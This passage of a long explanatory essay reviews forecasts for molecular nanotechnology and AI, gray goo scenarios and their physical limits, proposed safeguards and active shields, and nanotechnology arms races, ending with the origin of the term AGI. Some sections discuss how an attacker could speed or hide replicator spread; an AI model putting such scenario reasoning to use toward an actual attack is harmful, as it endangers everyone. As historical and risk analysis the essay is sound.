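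Later accounts have altered the estimate. Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous website about failed predictions, presents as Yudkowsky's words a forecast that molecular nanotechnology had a greater than 70 percent chance of arriving between 2003 and 2015 and would kill everyone by default. In the passage that den Otter quoted, however, 2003 and 2015 are dates for nanowar, and the 70 percent appears to come from subtracting 30 percent from 100.

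A more careful critique, the forum essay *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, counts among Yudkowsky's clear mistakes his belief that transformative nanotechnology would probably arrive "no later than 2010" and lead to extinction by default. That is close to what he feared, although *The Plan to Singularity* puts 2010 in the middle of its range rather than at the end. Yudkowsky was about twenty at the time, and his website now asks readers to treat anything he wrote before 2002 as someone else's work.

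Yudkowsky did not derive the 30 percent from anything. When Lyle Burkhead told the list that the discussion would look bizarre to an outsider, he replied that the Earth obviously had a 1 percent chance of being destroyed, so why not 10, 70 or 95 percent? This is a good reply to someone who thinks disaster is impossible, but it gives no reason to prefer 70 to 10. Brown, who knew the same arguments, thought humanity had a very good chance of surviving even without an early seed AI.

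### How the forecasts turned out

Some people doubted the dates but not the technologies. In *Is a Singularity Just Around the Corner?* (1998), Robin Hanson asked what it would take for the world economy to grow explosively. Historical trends suggested that this was about 150 years away. A new technology could bring it sooner only by improving almost every kind of capital, including the world's worst investments. An assembler that worked as Drexler described might well do this, so the argument does not rule out an early date. But a forecaster who predicts one has to show that the technology would improve capital this broadly, not only that it would work in a laboratory.

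Phoenix's forecast allowed more time than his own organization's. Kurzweil Library's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003) quotes him as having "very little doubt" that the technology would arrive within three decades, though it might take only ten years.

| Made in | Forecaster | Forecast | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Drexler | Effects of assemblers sweep the world in 10 to 50 years | Open until 2036 |
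| 1995 | Drexler, as quoted by Yudkowsky | Nanotechnology in 2015 | Missed |
| 1998 | Moravec | Cheap computers with the power of a brain in the 2020s | Met, by his own figure for the brain |
| 1998 | Bostrom | Superhuman AI by about 2033 | Open |
| 1998 | Hanson | Explosive economic growth in about 150 years, on past trends | Open |
| 1999 | Yudkowsky | Nanowar before 2015 | Missed |
| 1999 | Yudkowsky | Seed AI surpasses humans in 2020 | Missed |
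| 2000 | Yudkowsky | Nanotechnology 95% likely between 2002 and 2020 | Missed |
| 2000 | Yudkowsky | Uploading in 2040 | Open |
| 2003 | Center for Responsible Nanotechnology | Molecular manufacturing likely by 2015, almost certain by 2020 | Missed |
| 2003 | Phoenix | Molecular manufacturing within 30 years | Open until 2033 |
| 2004 | Freitas and Merkle | First assembler or nanofactory between 2015 and 2019 | Missed |
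| 2005 | Lenat | A singularity in less than 10 years | Missed |
| 2005 | Kurzweil | Full molecular nanotechnology around 2025 | Missed |
| 2005 | Kurzweil | Human-level AI in 2029, Singularity in 2045 | Open |
| 2008 | Treder | Molecular manufacturing almost certain by 2020 to 2025 | Missed |

Every predicted date for assemblers that has passed was too early. The two forecasts whose dates have not yet passed allowed thirty and fifty years. Many of the forecasters relied on the same trend in computer chips, so their errors were not independent and should count as fewer failures than they appear to be.

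Yudkowsky's estimate for nanotechnology is the easiest to compare with what happened, because it was conditional on neither human-level AI nor uploading arriving, and neither had by 2020. His two ranges fit a bell curve with a standard deviation of about four and a half years. That curve gives a chance of less than one in a thousand that assemblers would still not exist at the end of 2026, so he was wrong about the date and far too confident in it.

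The forecasts for AI have done better. A graphics card that costs about $1,000 now exceeds Moravec's 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second in the simple arithmetic that AI programs use. AI systems prove major theorems, write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of their research. No system has surpassed people at everything by redesigning itself without human help, so the seed AI forecast for 2020 is at least six years late. But Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 no longer looks eccentric, whereas nobody is close to building an assembler.

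Part of the reason is that AI turned out to need more computing power, and programs improved greatly when they got it. To build an assembler, chemists needed control over individual reactions. Transistor size was never the obstacle, and trends in chips did not measure progress toward that control.

Money also made a difference. The chip industry spent enormous sums to keep its trend going, while a few small laboratories worked on assemblers. Semiconductor Digest's *Breakin' the law* reports that Thomas Theis of IBM expected nanotechnology to begin replacing logic and memory devices in ten years or more, and that he expected engineers to build more complex systems in twenty to fifty years. It adds that little of this was likely to happen, at least on that schedule and in the United States, unless government and industry paid for nanotechnology as they had once paid for the transistor.

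## Runaway self-replicating machines

Drexler warned of runaway replicators in "Engines of Destruction", a chapter of his 1986 book. He argued that evolution has confined living things to what DNA and ribosomes can make, and that assemblers could make something better. Artificial plants whose leaves worked no better than the solar cells of the time could crowd out real ones. Tough artificial bacteria that ate anything could blow about like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. Replicators able to wipe out life might still be less interesting than a single species of crabgrass, which is why they are called "gray goo", though they need not be gray or gooey.

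The disaster happens only if someone builds a replicator that can run on common materials, it escapes, its numbers keep doubling in the open, and nobody stops it in time. The doubling is the easiest part to calculate, and it became the best-known part of the argument.

### Where the doubling stops

Drexler's replicator, which copies itself in 1,000 seconds, would have about 69 billion descendants after ten hours. If each machine has a billion atoms, mostly carbon, together they would weigh about as much as a grain of sand.

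| Time | Doublings | Total mass |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 36 | 1.4 milligrams |
| 18 hours | 66 | 1.5 tonnes |
| 29 hours | 106 | More than all the carbon in living things |
| 38 hours | 138 | More than the Earth |

Drexler meant the last row as a joke about exponential growth, since the bottle of chemicals would have run out long before. Gray goo would be limited by the carbon in the biosphere, about 10<sup>15</sup> kilograms, so the machines could double in number only about 106 times. They could not then consume the rest of the planet, because ordinary rock contains very little carbon and almost no usable energy.

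The table also shows that late detection would be useless at this speed. Ten doublings before the replicators used up all the carbon, they would have used only a thousandth of it, and people would have less than three hours left.

### Wind, sulphur and energy

Drexler did not work out whether replicators could keep to this schedule outdoors. Freitas (2000) made the first serious attempt in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*. He estimated that the simplest machine able to digest every kind of living matter would have about 70 million atoms and could copy itself in 100 seconds. He calculated that its descendants would consume the biosphere in a little over two hours if nothing slowed them down, and then looked for factors that would.

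Replicators light enough to float would travel with the wind, at about 10 metres a second. From a single starting point, they would take about a month to spread worldwide. Releasing them at 10,000 evenly spaced sites could cut that to six hours, and a million sites would cut it to 40 minutes. Wind speed would therefore seriously limit the spread of an accidental release, which starts in one place, but would hardly slow a well-organized attack.

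Scarce materials could also slow replication. The published designs for diamond-like machine parts use eight elements, and sulphur is the scarcest relative to the amount needed. A replicator that had to gather enough sulphur might take up to 41 times as long to make each copy. This limit applies to the designs of the 1990s, and an engineer who wanted a fast replicator would try to leave sulphur out.

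Living things are the best energy source available to a replicator. The plants and animals on an average square metre of land hold about ten times as much energy as a full day of bright sunshine delivers. Freitas pointed out that simpler replicators might specialize in other energy-rich, uniform materials, such as tyre rubber and the tar in roads. He thought these replicators could be the greatest danger in the near term. The world's road asphalt weighs only about 0.6 percent as much as the biosphere, but it forms a continuous path across every continent.

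If replicators consumed the biosphere slowly enough, plants would grow back as fast as they disappeared. The threshold is somewhere between 0.4 and 10 percent of the biosphere a year.

### How heat limits the speed

The most important limit Freitas identifies on runaway replication is waste heat. Drexler had estimated that molecular machinery not designed to save energy would give off about 100 megajoules for each kilogram it built. If too many replicators worked at once, their heat would cook the biomass they were consuming.

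The Earth's temperature settles where the heat it radiates equals the heat it receives. A hotter planet radiates more, so it can get rid of more heat from replicators. Freitas used this balance to find the shortest possible time for the last doubling, in seconds:

t = E / (2.8 × 10<sup>7</sup> T<sup>4</sup> − 1.75 × 10<sup>17</sup>)

Here E is the heat in joules that the last doubling releases, T is the Earth's temperature in kelvins, and the number on the right is the power of incoming sunlight in watts. The formula leaves out the greenhouse effect, so the Earth's starting temperature is 281 kelvins, or 8 °C.

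Replicators that copied themselves every 100 seconds would meet this limit early. If the Earth's temperature could rise no higher than 300 kelvins, they would have to slow down once they weighed 50 million tonnes, only 0.001 percent of the biosphere's mass. From then on they could add only a fixed mass each day, so each doubling would take twice as long as the one before. The whole slow stage would last about twice as long as its final doubling, and Freitas estimates that it would take seven months in this case.

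His best-known figure is 20 months, for replicators that warm the Earth by only 4 degrees, which he thought was about the smallest rise that climate monitoring would detect immediately. But the formula gives about 19 months for the last doubling alone. By the rule he used for the hotter case, the slow stage would last more than three years.

A larger error runs the other way. Freitas's times require E to be 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> joules, which is 100 megajoules for every kilogram of the biosphere. Drexler's figure was for every kilogram of finished machine. By Freitas's own estimate, finished machines could weigh at most 23 percent as much as the biosphere, because that is its share of carbon, and the last doubling would build only half of them:

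E = 100 MJ/kg × ½ × 0.23 × 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> kg ≈ 5.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> J

This is about a ninth of the heat he assumed. It is close to what the remaining half of the biosphere would release if it burned like wood, so replicators feeding on that half could hardly give off much more.

| Warming | Slow stage with Freitas's heat | Slow stage with the corrected heat |
|---|---|---|
| 4 degrees | 38 months | 19 weeks |
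| 19 degrees | 7 months | 26 days |
| 92 degrees (water boils) | 1 month | 4 days |

Freitas's main point still holds after the correction. Replicators that spread faster would give off more heat, and even the lowest-power case in the table releases about 10<sup>16</sup> watts, roughly a thousand times the power that people used in 2000, which nobody could overlook. But people would have weeks or a few months to respond, whereas Freitas had estimated most of two years.

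### Plankton, lichens and dust

Freitas also considered replicators that would multiply on something other than living matter, and destroy the biosphere afterwards or as a side effect.

| Variant | Raw material | Freitas's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Gray plankton | Methane and carbon dioxide in and under the sea | Seabed warming would reveal them at about 20,000 tonnes |
| Gray lichens | Rock, with sunlight for energy | 2.6 years to equal the mass of the biosphere |
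| Gray dust | Air, with sunlight for energy | Two days to block out the sun |

The plankton would have used less than a billionth of the sea's carbon when instruments could first detect them. A billionfold increase takes only thirty doublings, which would take about eight hours at 1,000 seconds each, unless a shortage of energy slowed the machines first.

Gray dust, the most alarming variant, would be made almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, all of which are in the air. Each particle would need a graphite coat to protect it from ultraviolet light, so the best size would be about half a micron across. Each particle would copy itself in about 2,750 seconds. Starting from one particle, the dust would dim the sun by 1 percent after 1.85 days and block it completely after 2.0 days.

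The warning time is the gap between those times. Growing a hundredfold takes 4.6 copying times (the natural logarithm of 100), or three and a half hours. Freitas hoped better dust monitors could detect the particles at a hundred-millionth of their final number. By the same arithmetic, this would lengthen the warning to about 14 hours.

He proposed cleaning the air with a mesh of fibres a nanometre thick. Factories would make 88,000 tonnes of defensive machines in advance, none of them able to copy itself. Released from a million sites, the machines would spread the mesh around the whole Earth and lower it through the atmosphere in about a day. They would also have to deal with dust inside living things, since every person's lungs would contain about 10,000 particles by the time the dust had dimmed sunlight by 1 percent.

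Hal Finney, in a mailing-list post of May 2000, thought the net was unpromising because the whole job would start again if it missed any particles. He hoped instead that nobody could build a replicator from those four elements, and Freitas himself thought building one would be very difficult. But Finney gave too much weight to the two-day figure, which ignores the time the wind would need to carry dust around the world from one place, about a month. The sky could darken in two days only if someone released the dust at many sites.

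An attacker might also build machines to kill rather than eat, which would multiply quietly and then all turn destructive at once. Freitas calculated that 40 grams of such machines could kill a person in a second by drilling through tissue, while a milligram would need 60 years. Machines that carried a poison would need far less than 40 grams. He concluded that defenders should find the machines while they were still multiplying. To monitor every plant, animal and fungus, he proposed about 10<sup>21</sup> inspection machines, which would visit each living cell for 100 seconds once a year. Together they would fill only 1,000 cubic metres and use 10 gigawatts.

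### Finney's objections and Bradbury's reply

Two days before his post about dust, Finney had written a longer criticism, *Freitas on Gray Goo* (Finney, 2000). He thanked Freitas for putting numbers into a vague debate, then attacked the conclusions Freitas drew from them. The 20-month case required the goo to stay cool enough to escape notice while it ate the world. This made no sense to Finney, because people would notice the destruction itself ("Hey, we just lost New York"), so the goo would have no reason to go slowly.

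He also objected to the 100-megajoule figure. Drexler had given it for machinery whose designers did not care about wasting energy, but Freitas had applied it to replicators designed to hide their heat. Green plants use 38 megajoules per kilogram of carbon, and Drexler thought 0.1 was possible in theory. At 10 megajoules, Freitas's estimate of seven months would fall to about three weeks.

Finney's strongest criticism was of Freitas's proposed defence. Freitas had shown that people could detect gray goo but had said much less about how they would destroy it. His inspection machines, able to enter every cell on Earth, would be among the most advanced products of nanotechnology imaginable, yet he assumed they would face replicators less efficient than a plant. Finney thought gray goo could have destroyed the world ten times over before anyone finished building such a defence.

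Robert Bradbury, who had commented on drafts of the paper and prepared its web version, answered the next morning. He agreed that the 20-month case was unrealistic, and said the paper was meant only to set limits. He thought the exact number of months mattered little, because people who had stockpiled weapons against replicators could deploy them within days or weeks, and 20 months would not save people without a stockpile. He admitted that when he first read the paper, he had thought 20 months was far too short and "we are all doomed".

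Bradbury replied that energy-efficient machines have to be slow. A process wastes little energy only if each step is nearly reversible, and such steps take time. He knew of no evidence that a replicator could be both fast and efficient, and he expected early ones to be worse than living cells, which evolution has been improving for billions of years.

The physics is sound, but it helps the defenders less than Bradbury thought, because the heat limit already forces fast replicators to slow down. Suppose a machine takes 10,000 seconds to copy itself instead of 100, and in return gives off only 10 megajoules per kilogram. By Freitas's method, it would reach the heat limit in about 8 days and finish 23 days later. The fast, wasteful machine would need seven months, so a designer who wanted to finish sooner would choose the one that copies itself more slowly.

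Bradbury gave a better answer to the mismatch between attack and defence. Satellites and gas sensors, which already existed, would be the first line of defence, and inspection machines would follow as replicators became more sophisticated. He added that destroying a precise machine takes much less energy than building one, and suggested neutron beams as a weapon. But a beam strong enough to destroy replicators scattered through a forest would also kill the forest. Bradbury accepted collateral damage as a necessary evil, as it is in the human immune system.

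### Factories that cannot escape

In "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" (2004), Phoenix and Drexler asked why anyone would build such a replicator. They argued that useful molecular manufacturing does not need machines that can copy themselves in the open. A desktop nanofactory would contain many tiny tools, fixed in place, that make small blocks and join them into larger ones. The factory could make another factory on its owner's command, so production could still grow exponentially. The Foresight Institute's *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) compares a tool taken out of the factory to a light bulb taken out of its socket, since neither works when disconnected.

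A list from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Freitas and Merkle quote, makes clear how much a factory tool lacks. Gray goo would need five abilities in one tiny package:

- moving through the environment;
- keeping out ultraviolet light and harmful chemicals;
- carrying its own blueprints and a computer to read them;
- breaking down random materials into usable ones;
- building a complete copy of itself.

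A factory tool needs only part of the last ability. A manufacturer has no reason to include the rest, which would add cost and make the product worse.

Newspapers reported that Drexler had changed his mind about gray goo. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, explained that he no longer thought manufacturing would rely on swarms of small replicators, and regretted not describing desktop factories sooner. He called gray goo "an obsolete distraction". He still believed that the laws of physics allow runaway replicators, and that it would have been irresponsible to write about the benefits of nanotechnology without the dangers. Given another chance, he would have called the scenario "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication", so that fewer people would remember it.

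Drexler changed his mind less than the headlines suggested. In 1986 he had already written that replicators would be easy to make harmless, and that the greater problem would be stopping people from stealing and abusing them.

### Accident and intention

The center concluded that molecular manufacturing poses "absolutely no risk" of gray goo by accident. That claim is too strong because it assumes everyone will build the recommended kind of factory. Freitas had allowed for one kind of accident, in which gray goo might emerge from deliberate attempts to create artificial life, perhaps with programs that evolve their own designs. Even then, someone would have to be trying to make a free-living machine.

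| Step | By accident | On purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding on common materials | Unlikely, since factory tools have no use for this ability | Very difficult, but a determined team could work on it |
| Getting out | Possible if a laboratory already has a free-living replicator | The builders release it |
| Doubling across the world | At least a month from one site, at the speed of the wind | Hours, from thousands of sites |
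| Meeting no resistance | Nobody has designed it to hide | The builders can study the defences first |

An ordinary factory machine is unlikely to turn into gray goo by mutation. Drexler noted that most computer programs fail when changed at random, whereas living things have evolved the ability to vary and survive. Designers could also give each machine several copies of its instructions, so that it could correct a damaged one.

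Phoenix and Drexler's argument about incentives applies well to accidents but less well to deliberate misuse. The center saw little military use for gray goo but thought blackmailers might want it. It also worried about hobbyists, because thousands of people have written and released computer viruses with no prospect of profit. Freitas (2006) conceded in *Molecular Manufacturing: Too Dangerous to Allow?* that a safe version of a technology does not stop anyone from building a dangerous one. Phoenix and Drexler thought other weapons would be easier to make and attract more money. If they are right, a government is unlikely to choose gray goo, but someone who wants destruction for its own sake still might.

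### Safe designs and the Foresight Guidelines

Drexler's early safeguards were mostly ways to keep useful replicators under control. Designers could give each machine a counter that stops it after a set number of copies, or make it depend on an artificial "vitamin" that exists only in the laboratory. Merkle proposed a "broadcast" design, in which a replicator carries no complete plans and receives its instructions from an outside computer, so it stops if it loses the signal.

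Drexler imagined a sealed laboratory the size of a thumb for researchers who needed to experiment freely. Its workspace would be no wider than a hair but would hold millions of assemblers. If anyone tried to open it, a small charge would burn everything inside. Even children could then design voracious replicators safely. But the laboratory would have to let information out to be useful, so a hostile user could perfect a replicator inside it and then build the same design on an unrestricted assembler elsewhere. Drexler regarded such measures as a way to gain time.

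Drexler, Merkle, Peterson and nine others met in Monterey, California, in February 1999 to turn ideas like these into rules, according to the Foresight Institute. The first public version of the Foresight Guidelines followed in June 2000. Its first principle for developers was that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000) presented the document as the start of an open discussion. The guidelines had reached their sixth draft by April 2006.

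In the draft *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, Jacobstein (2006) wrote that accepting responsibility for the risks "is not optional". In practice, compliance was voluntary because a private institute could not compel anyone. The Guidelines also covered machines that did not exist, so no laboratory had to change its work to comply. They would have been most useful to well-meaning developers, who were already the least likely to build gray goo.

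Freitas wanted enforceable legal limits on self-replicating machines. In 2000 he called for an immediate international moratorium on experiments with free-living artificial replicators, though he would have allowed computer simulations to continue. He also called for constant infrared observation of the Earth from satellites and a long-term programme to develop defences. In 2006 he argued that governments already sort drugs, explosives and aircraft by danger and ban only the worst kinds. He opposed a ban on the whole field, like the one Bill Joy had proposed, because it would stop responsible groups from preparing defences while others carried on in secret.

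His comparison with fire is less reassuring. He wrote that people use fire safely because they have extinguishers, sprinklers, fire brigades and water-dropping aircraft for fires of increasing size. But cities learned to fight fires by losing many buildings, and nobody would survive to learn from gray goo that got past the last line of defence.

### The argument over active shields

Drexler expected that someone would eventually build a dangerous replicator despite any rules against it. He proposed an active shield, a permanent defence of nanomachines that would patrol the environment as white blood cells patrol the body. He pointed out that cells have survived viruses for more than a billion years, and that defenders would already be in place, with stockpiles ready and detailed knowledge of what belongs in their environment.

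Drexler's comparison with immune systems supports a weaker conclusion than he wanted. Immune systems often fail, and life continues because other individuals and species survive. If a shield for the whole biosphere failed, there would be no other biosphere to survive. Drexler also admitted that a dangerous replicator would be far simpler to design than a shield, as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system, so he expected the threat to exist for some time before the defence did. He hoped automated engineering would shorten this period by doing a million years of design work in one year.

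In 2006 Freitas and Michael Vassar drafted a plan for such a defence, the NanoShield, for the Lifeboat Foundation, a group that promotes protection against threats to human survival. Joy had already objected to the idea in 2000, telling Freitas that any such shield seemed "so outlandishly dangerous" that he could not imagine anyone deploying it. His concern was reasonable because a shield would be a worldwide population of machines authorised to destroy whatever they classed as a threat, and a classification error could do as much harm as an attack. Freitas replied that without defences, an attack would succeed.

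In the January 1999 discussion of Billy Brown's forecasts, Yudkowsky called shields "a pipe dream" for a different reason. He accepted that they might stop malfunctioning assemblers, but wrote that "military red goo will win every single time". On the list, "red goo" meant replicators built as weapons, and "blue goo" meant replicators that police them. The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, who was studying the question with a colleague, answered that effective red goo and effective immune systems both looked hard to build.

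Yudkowsky then pointed out that nobody had proposed a shield that could survive nuclear weapons. Sandberg compared this to demanding that a lift's safety systems work when someone blows up the building. He wrote that a shield is useless against a nuclear explosion, but that nuclear weapons don't help against an enemy you cannot find. He wanted people to list the weapons and the defences against each one, and look for gaps.

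Sandberg was right that a defence can be worth having even if it does not stop everything. But matching weapons with defences one at a time ignores the attacker's freedom to choose which weapons to use and when. A country with nuclear weapons could bomb the factories that maintain a shield, then release its replicators. Neither man offered calculations to show who would win, and "every single time" was a guess.

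Drexler had claimed less for shields than Yudkowsky supposed. He wrote that nobody could predict the outcome of an open arms race between powers with replicators. He assumed that whoever built assemblers first would use the lead to keep any rival from catching up, so his shield had to defeat only what someone could build in secret. Yudkowsky had conceded only that shields might stop malfunctions. Neither man settled whether shields could stop a deliberate attack by a small group, the case Drexler had in mind.

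## War and arms races with nanotechnology

Many people who took molecular nanotechnology seriously feared war more than accidents. Gray goo would be hard to build and of little use to anyone, whereas governments pay for weapons. In The Kurzweil Library's *Worse Than Gray Goo* (2004), Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology expected arms races long before amateurs could release dangerous goo. The weapons would destroy much faster than goo, and leaders could justify using them more easily because the weapons would be controllable.

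### Drexler's leading force

Drexler expected whoever first combined assemblers with automated engineering to gain a temporary but overwhelming military advantage. He called this group "the leading force". Nuclear weapons can destroy cities and armies but cannot occupy territory or govern people, so a disarmed population might still resist a nuclear power. Drexler thought replicators and AI would remove that possibility, because an aggressive state could use them to rule or exterminate even "a nation of Gandhis". He considered several ways to avoid this danger and found fault with each.

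| Strategy | Drexler's objection |
|---|---|
| Ban the research in one country or alliance | A more repressive state takes the lead |
| Agree on a worldwide ban | Biochemistry shades into nanotechnology and computing into AI, with no natural place to stop; inspectors cannot find microscopic machines or hidden software |
| Suppress the research by force | One power would have to conquer nuclear-armed rivals, then restrain itself for ever |
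| Run a secret crash programme | The Soviet Union would find out and might attack while it still could |
| Keep a balance of power | With fast replicators, "a lag of a single day could be fatal" |
| Develop the technology jointly | Two gunmen with weapons drawn are evenly matched, but whoever shoots first wins |

Drexler concluded that the democracies, which already led in software and biotechnology, should stay far enough ahead to proceed carefully. He thought they should work as openly as they could, offer the Soviet Union a part in the project, and use the time to build active shields. They might also destroy the records of how they made the first assemblers, to delay imitators.

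Drexler's objection to a crash programme also applies to his own plan. A rival that sees another country approaching overwhelming power has a reason to attack early, however open the project is. Drexler replied that opponents would see no advantage in attacking if the democracies were strong and left other governments in control of their own territory. But he also expected the leading force to stop any opponent from catching up, which a rival could hardly regard as harmless.

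He also treated the democracies as a single side. The Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, a chapter of the 1991 book *Unbounding the Future*, describes a scenario in which Japan leads in nanotechnology, followed by Europe and then the United States, and hostility grows between Europe and Japan. Strategists in the scenario play war games with the new technology and "come away shaken".

### Arsenals without a cost limit

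Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland made the most detailed case that nanotechnology would lead to war. In *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper for a Foresight Institute conference, he showed little interest in exotic weapons. He thought someone could make a germ that killed only people with certain DNA, but that it would endanger its makers and be useless against an enemy whose machines fought without people. He saw war as a contest to destroy the enemy's capabilities first, so he thought numbers and speed mattered more than ingenuity.

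He thought American planners had drawn the wrong lesson from their quick victory over Iraq in 1991. Iraq had older technology and no allies, so its defeat did not show how a war between equals would go. The United States was then spending nearly as much on its military as the rest of the world combined, although its lead in industrial technology was a few years at most. Other countries could have built similar weapons, but they had little reason to pay for them.

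Replicators would remove most of the cost of expanding a military. A country's strength would then depend first on its technology and second on its raw materials, and Gubrud believed most countries had enough materials for an arsenal many times larger than any in history. He doubted that many governments would forgo such an enormous increase in power for long when it cost so little, especially once a neighbour had started to build.

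Gubrud also expected new reasons to fight. Countries that made everything at home would trade less and so have less to lose from a quarrel. Assemblers would also make it practical to mine and build in Antarctica, the oceans and space, where ownership is disputed or undefined. He thought this could divide even friendly democracies.

### What a two-hour delay costs

In Gubrud's picture of mature molecular manufacturing, the basic machines might copy themselves in fifteen minutes. They would then build more specialized machines, which would make the weapons, and the whole build-up might take as little as a day. Each generation of copying that a country missed would leave it with half the relative strength it would otherwise have had. If d is the delay and τ the time a machine needs to copy itself, the leader's advantage is

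R = 2<sup>d/τ</sup>

With a doubling every 15 minutes, a side that starts two hours late is eight doublings behind, which gives the leader a 256-to-1 advantage. This ratio holds only while both sides can keep doubling, and Gubrud expected them to start running short of materials and energy within hours.

Energy would probably run short early. Suppose each side starts with one tonne of replicators and has 500 gigawatts of power, roughly the average output of all the power stations in the United States. At Drexler's figure of 100 megajoules per kilogram, that power could build 18,000 tonnes an hour. The leader reaches this limit after about three hours, and then adds 18,000 tonnes every hour instead of doubling.

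| Hours since the leader started | Leader | Rival, two hours behind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 256 tonnes | 1 tonne | 256 to 1 |
| 3 | 4,100 tonnes | 16 tonnes | 256 to 1 |
| 4 | 22,000 tonnes | 256 tonnes | 86 to 1 |
| 5 | 40,000 tonnes | 4,100 tonnes | 10 to 1 |
| 6 | 58,000 tonnes | 22,000 tonnes | 2.6 to 1 |
| 12 | 166,000 tonnes | 130,000 tonnes | 1.3 to 1 |
| 24 | 382,000 tonnes | 346,000 tonnes | 1.1 to 1 |

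Machines that needed only a tenth of the energy would prolong the doubling by less than an hour. Countries that also used replicators to build power stations could sustain the doubling for longer, but they would eventually run short of sunlight or materials.

The lead therefore disappears within a day, which may make war more likely, because a government that expects to lose its advantage that soon has a reason to attack first. Gubrud imagined a weaker country that builds up first in secret and feels compelled to strike when its enemies find out. He also imagined a superpower that attacks a fast-growing rival before the rival can catch up. But a few hours is very little time to decide on a war and win it. The table also covers only new production, and the country that started late would still have its old weapons, including any nuclear missiles.

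This argument depends on machines copying themselves very quickly. If a machine took a month to copy itself, a two-hour delay would reduce a country's relative strength by about 0.2 percent, which is too little to start a war over. Gubrud acknowledged that early systems would probably be slower and need special facilities, such as vats of fluid.

### The advantage of striking first

During the Cold War, submarines made a surprise attack less tempting because an attacker could not find and destroy them all. Gubrud expected vast numbers of tiny sensors to make it impossible to hide anything as large as a missile submarine. The oceans and the space around the Earth belong to nobody, so in an arms race both sides would fill them with small armed machines, and the two forces would mix.

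Such forces would be very vulnerable to a coordinated surprise attack. The attacker could send an encrypted order in advance, telling every machine to fire at the same instant. If the projectiles travelled a kilometre a second, a target a kilometre away would have one second to react, and a target a metre away would have a thousandth of a second. A warning travelling at the speed of light needs 67 thousandths of a second to go halfway round the Earth, so it would arrive too late for the closer target. As the two sides built more machines, the average distance between enemies would shrink and the advantage of firing first would grow.

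The argument is strongest at sea and in orbit. On land, each side can keep its forces behind a border, so the time needed for an attack cannot fall towards zero. Gubrud still thought hypersonic missiles near a border could do terrible damage within minutes, and he suggested that countries might have to defend the rock beneath their territory against tunnelling machines. But if the danger comes mainly from the two sides' forces mixing, an agreement to keep them apart would remove much of it.

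### Whether nuclear weapons would still deter

Two countries with large nuclear arsenals have good reason to avoid war, however many other weapons they have. Gubrud described several ways nanotechnology might weaken this deterrent. Assembler-built machines could dig deep shelters for a whole population, perhaps within days, and build a transport system that could empty the cities in a few hours. Factories could produce interceptors in almost any number. A government might then believe that it could survive and win a nuclear war.

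Spying devices as small as insects could enter a rival's territory and wait beside its missiles, ready to disable them on command. Governments have generally tolerated peacetime spying, but for a country that had fallen behind, finding such devices might be the last warning before it lost its arsenal. Its leaders would have to decide quickly whether the war had already started.

The main reason to doubt this argument, which Gubrud also gave, is that nuclear arsenals can grow too. He estimated that the United States could build hundreds of thousands of warheads with ordinary technology, and millions with assemblers. Radiation would probably damage small machines easily, so countries might counter them with bombs designed to make whole regions radioactive. The result would be another balance of terror, which he called "incomprehensibly more terrifying, and yet still perhaps unstable".

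This possibility fits poorly with his conclusion that nanotechnology will make deterrence obsolete. A defence against nuclear weapons has to be almost perfect, since one warhead can destroy a city. A government that attacked first would be relying on shelters, interceptors and sabotage devices that nobody had used in a war to protect its cities. His argument gives nuclear powers good reason to be nervous, but it doesn't show that they would stop fearing each other.

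Later assessments are also divided. *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* (Umbrello and Baum, 2018) lists help with nuclear disarmament among the possible benefits of assemblers, and violence by rogue actors among the possible harms.

### Artificial general intelligence

Gubrud thought advanced AI could create the same instability even if assemblers proved unworkable. In his view, people limited the scale of industry and war more than materials did, because they get tired, make mistakes and resist being sent into senseless wars. If machines could replace people in every job, from running a mine to planning a battle, a country's industry could expand without them. A fully automated production system is a slow replicator, since it can in principle build another one.

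He needed a name for AI of this kind and called it "artificial general intelligence". This is the earliest known use of the term. By his definition, such systems:

- rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed;
- can acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge;
- can do the work of a human mind in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations".

They need not be modelled on the brain, and they need not be conscious. Gubrud cared only about whether they could replace people.

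The term had no influence at first, and other researchers coined it again. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on human-level AI and thought its working title, "Real AI", was too controversial. He asked friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel then spread the term and learned of Gubrud's paper only a few years later.

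The meaning of AGI is still unsettled. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived with the model GPT-6 Astra. Neither defined the term. The society points to the model's high scores on a test in which it explores unfamiliar environments and works out what to do. Gubrud's definition would also require evidence that the model could replace the people who run a mine or a factory.

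An arms race based on AI alone would be much slower than one based on assemblers. If an automated industry took a year to double, a country that started a year late would face odds of only two to one. Diplomats would have time to act, and a surprise attack would be less tempting. Gubrud thought the worst case might be for both technologies to arrive together, or for assemblers to arrive after AI was ready. This view counts against Yudkowsky's plan to build AI first.

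### How large the lead would be

Drexler expected the first country to achieve molecular manufacturing to gain overwhelming power, whereas Gubrud thought several countries would achieve it at about the same time. Research was going on all over the world, and he expected a race to begin only when assemblers seemed about five years away. He thought being early would be so expensive that even an all-out programme would gain a country only a few years. He also doubted that elected politicians would dare to attack a large nuclear power that had not provoked them.

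If machines can copy themselves in fifteen minutes, a country that finished its programme a month early could use all its available materials and energy before the next country started production. On Gubrud's own figures, then, a near-tie in research could give one country the decisive lead he thought unlikely.

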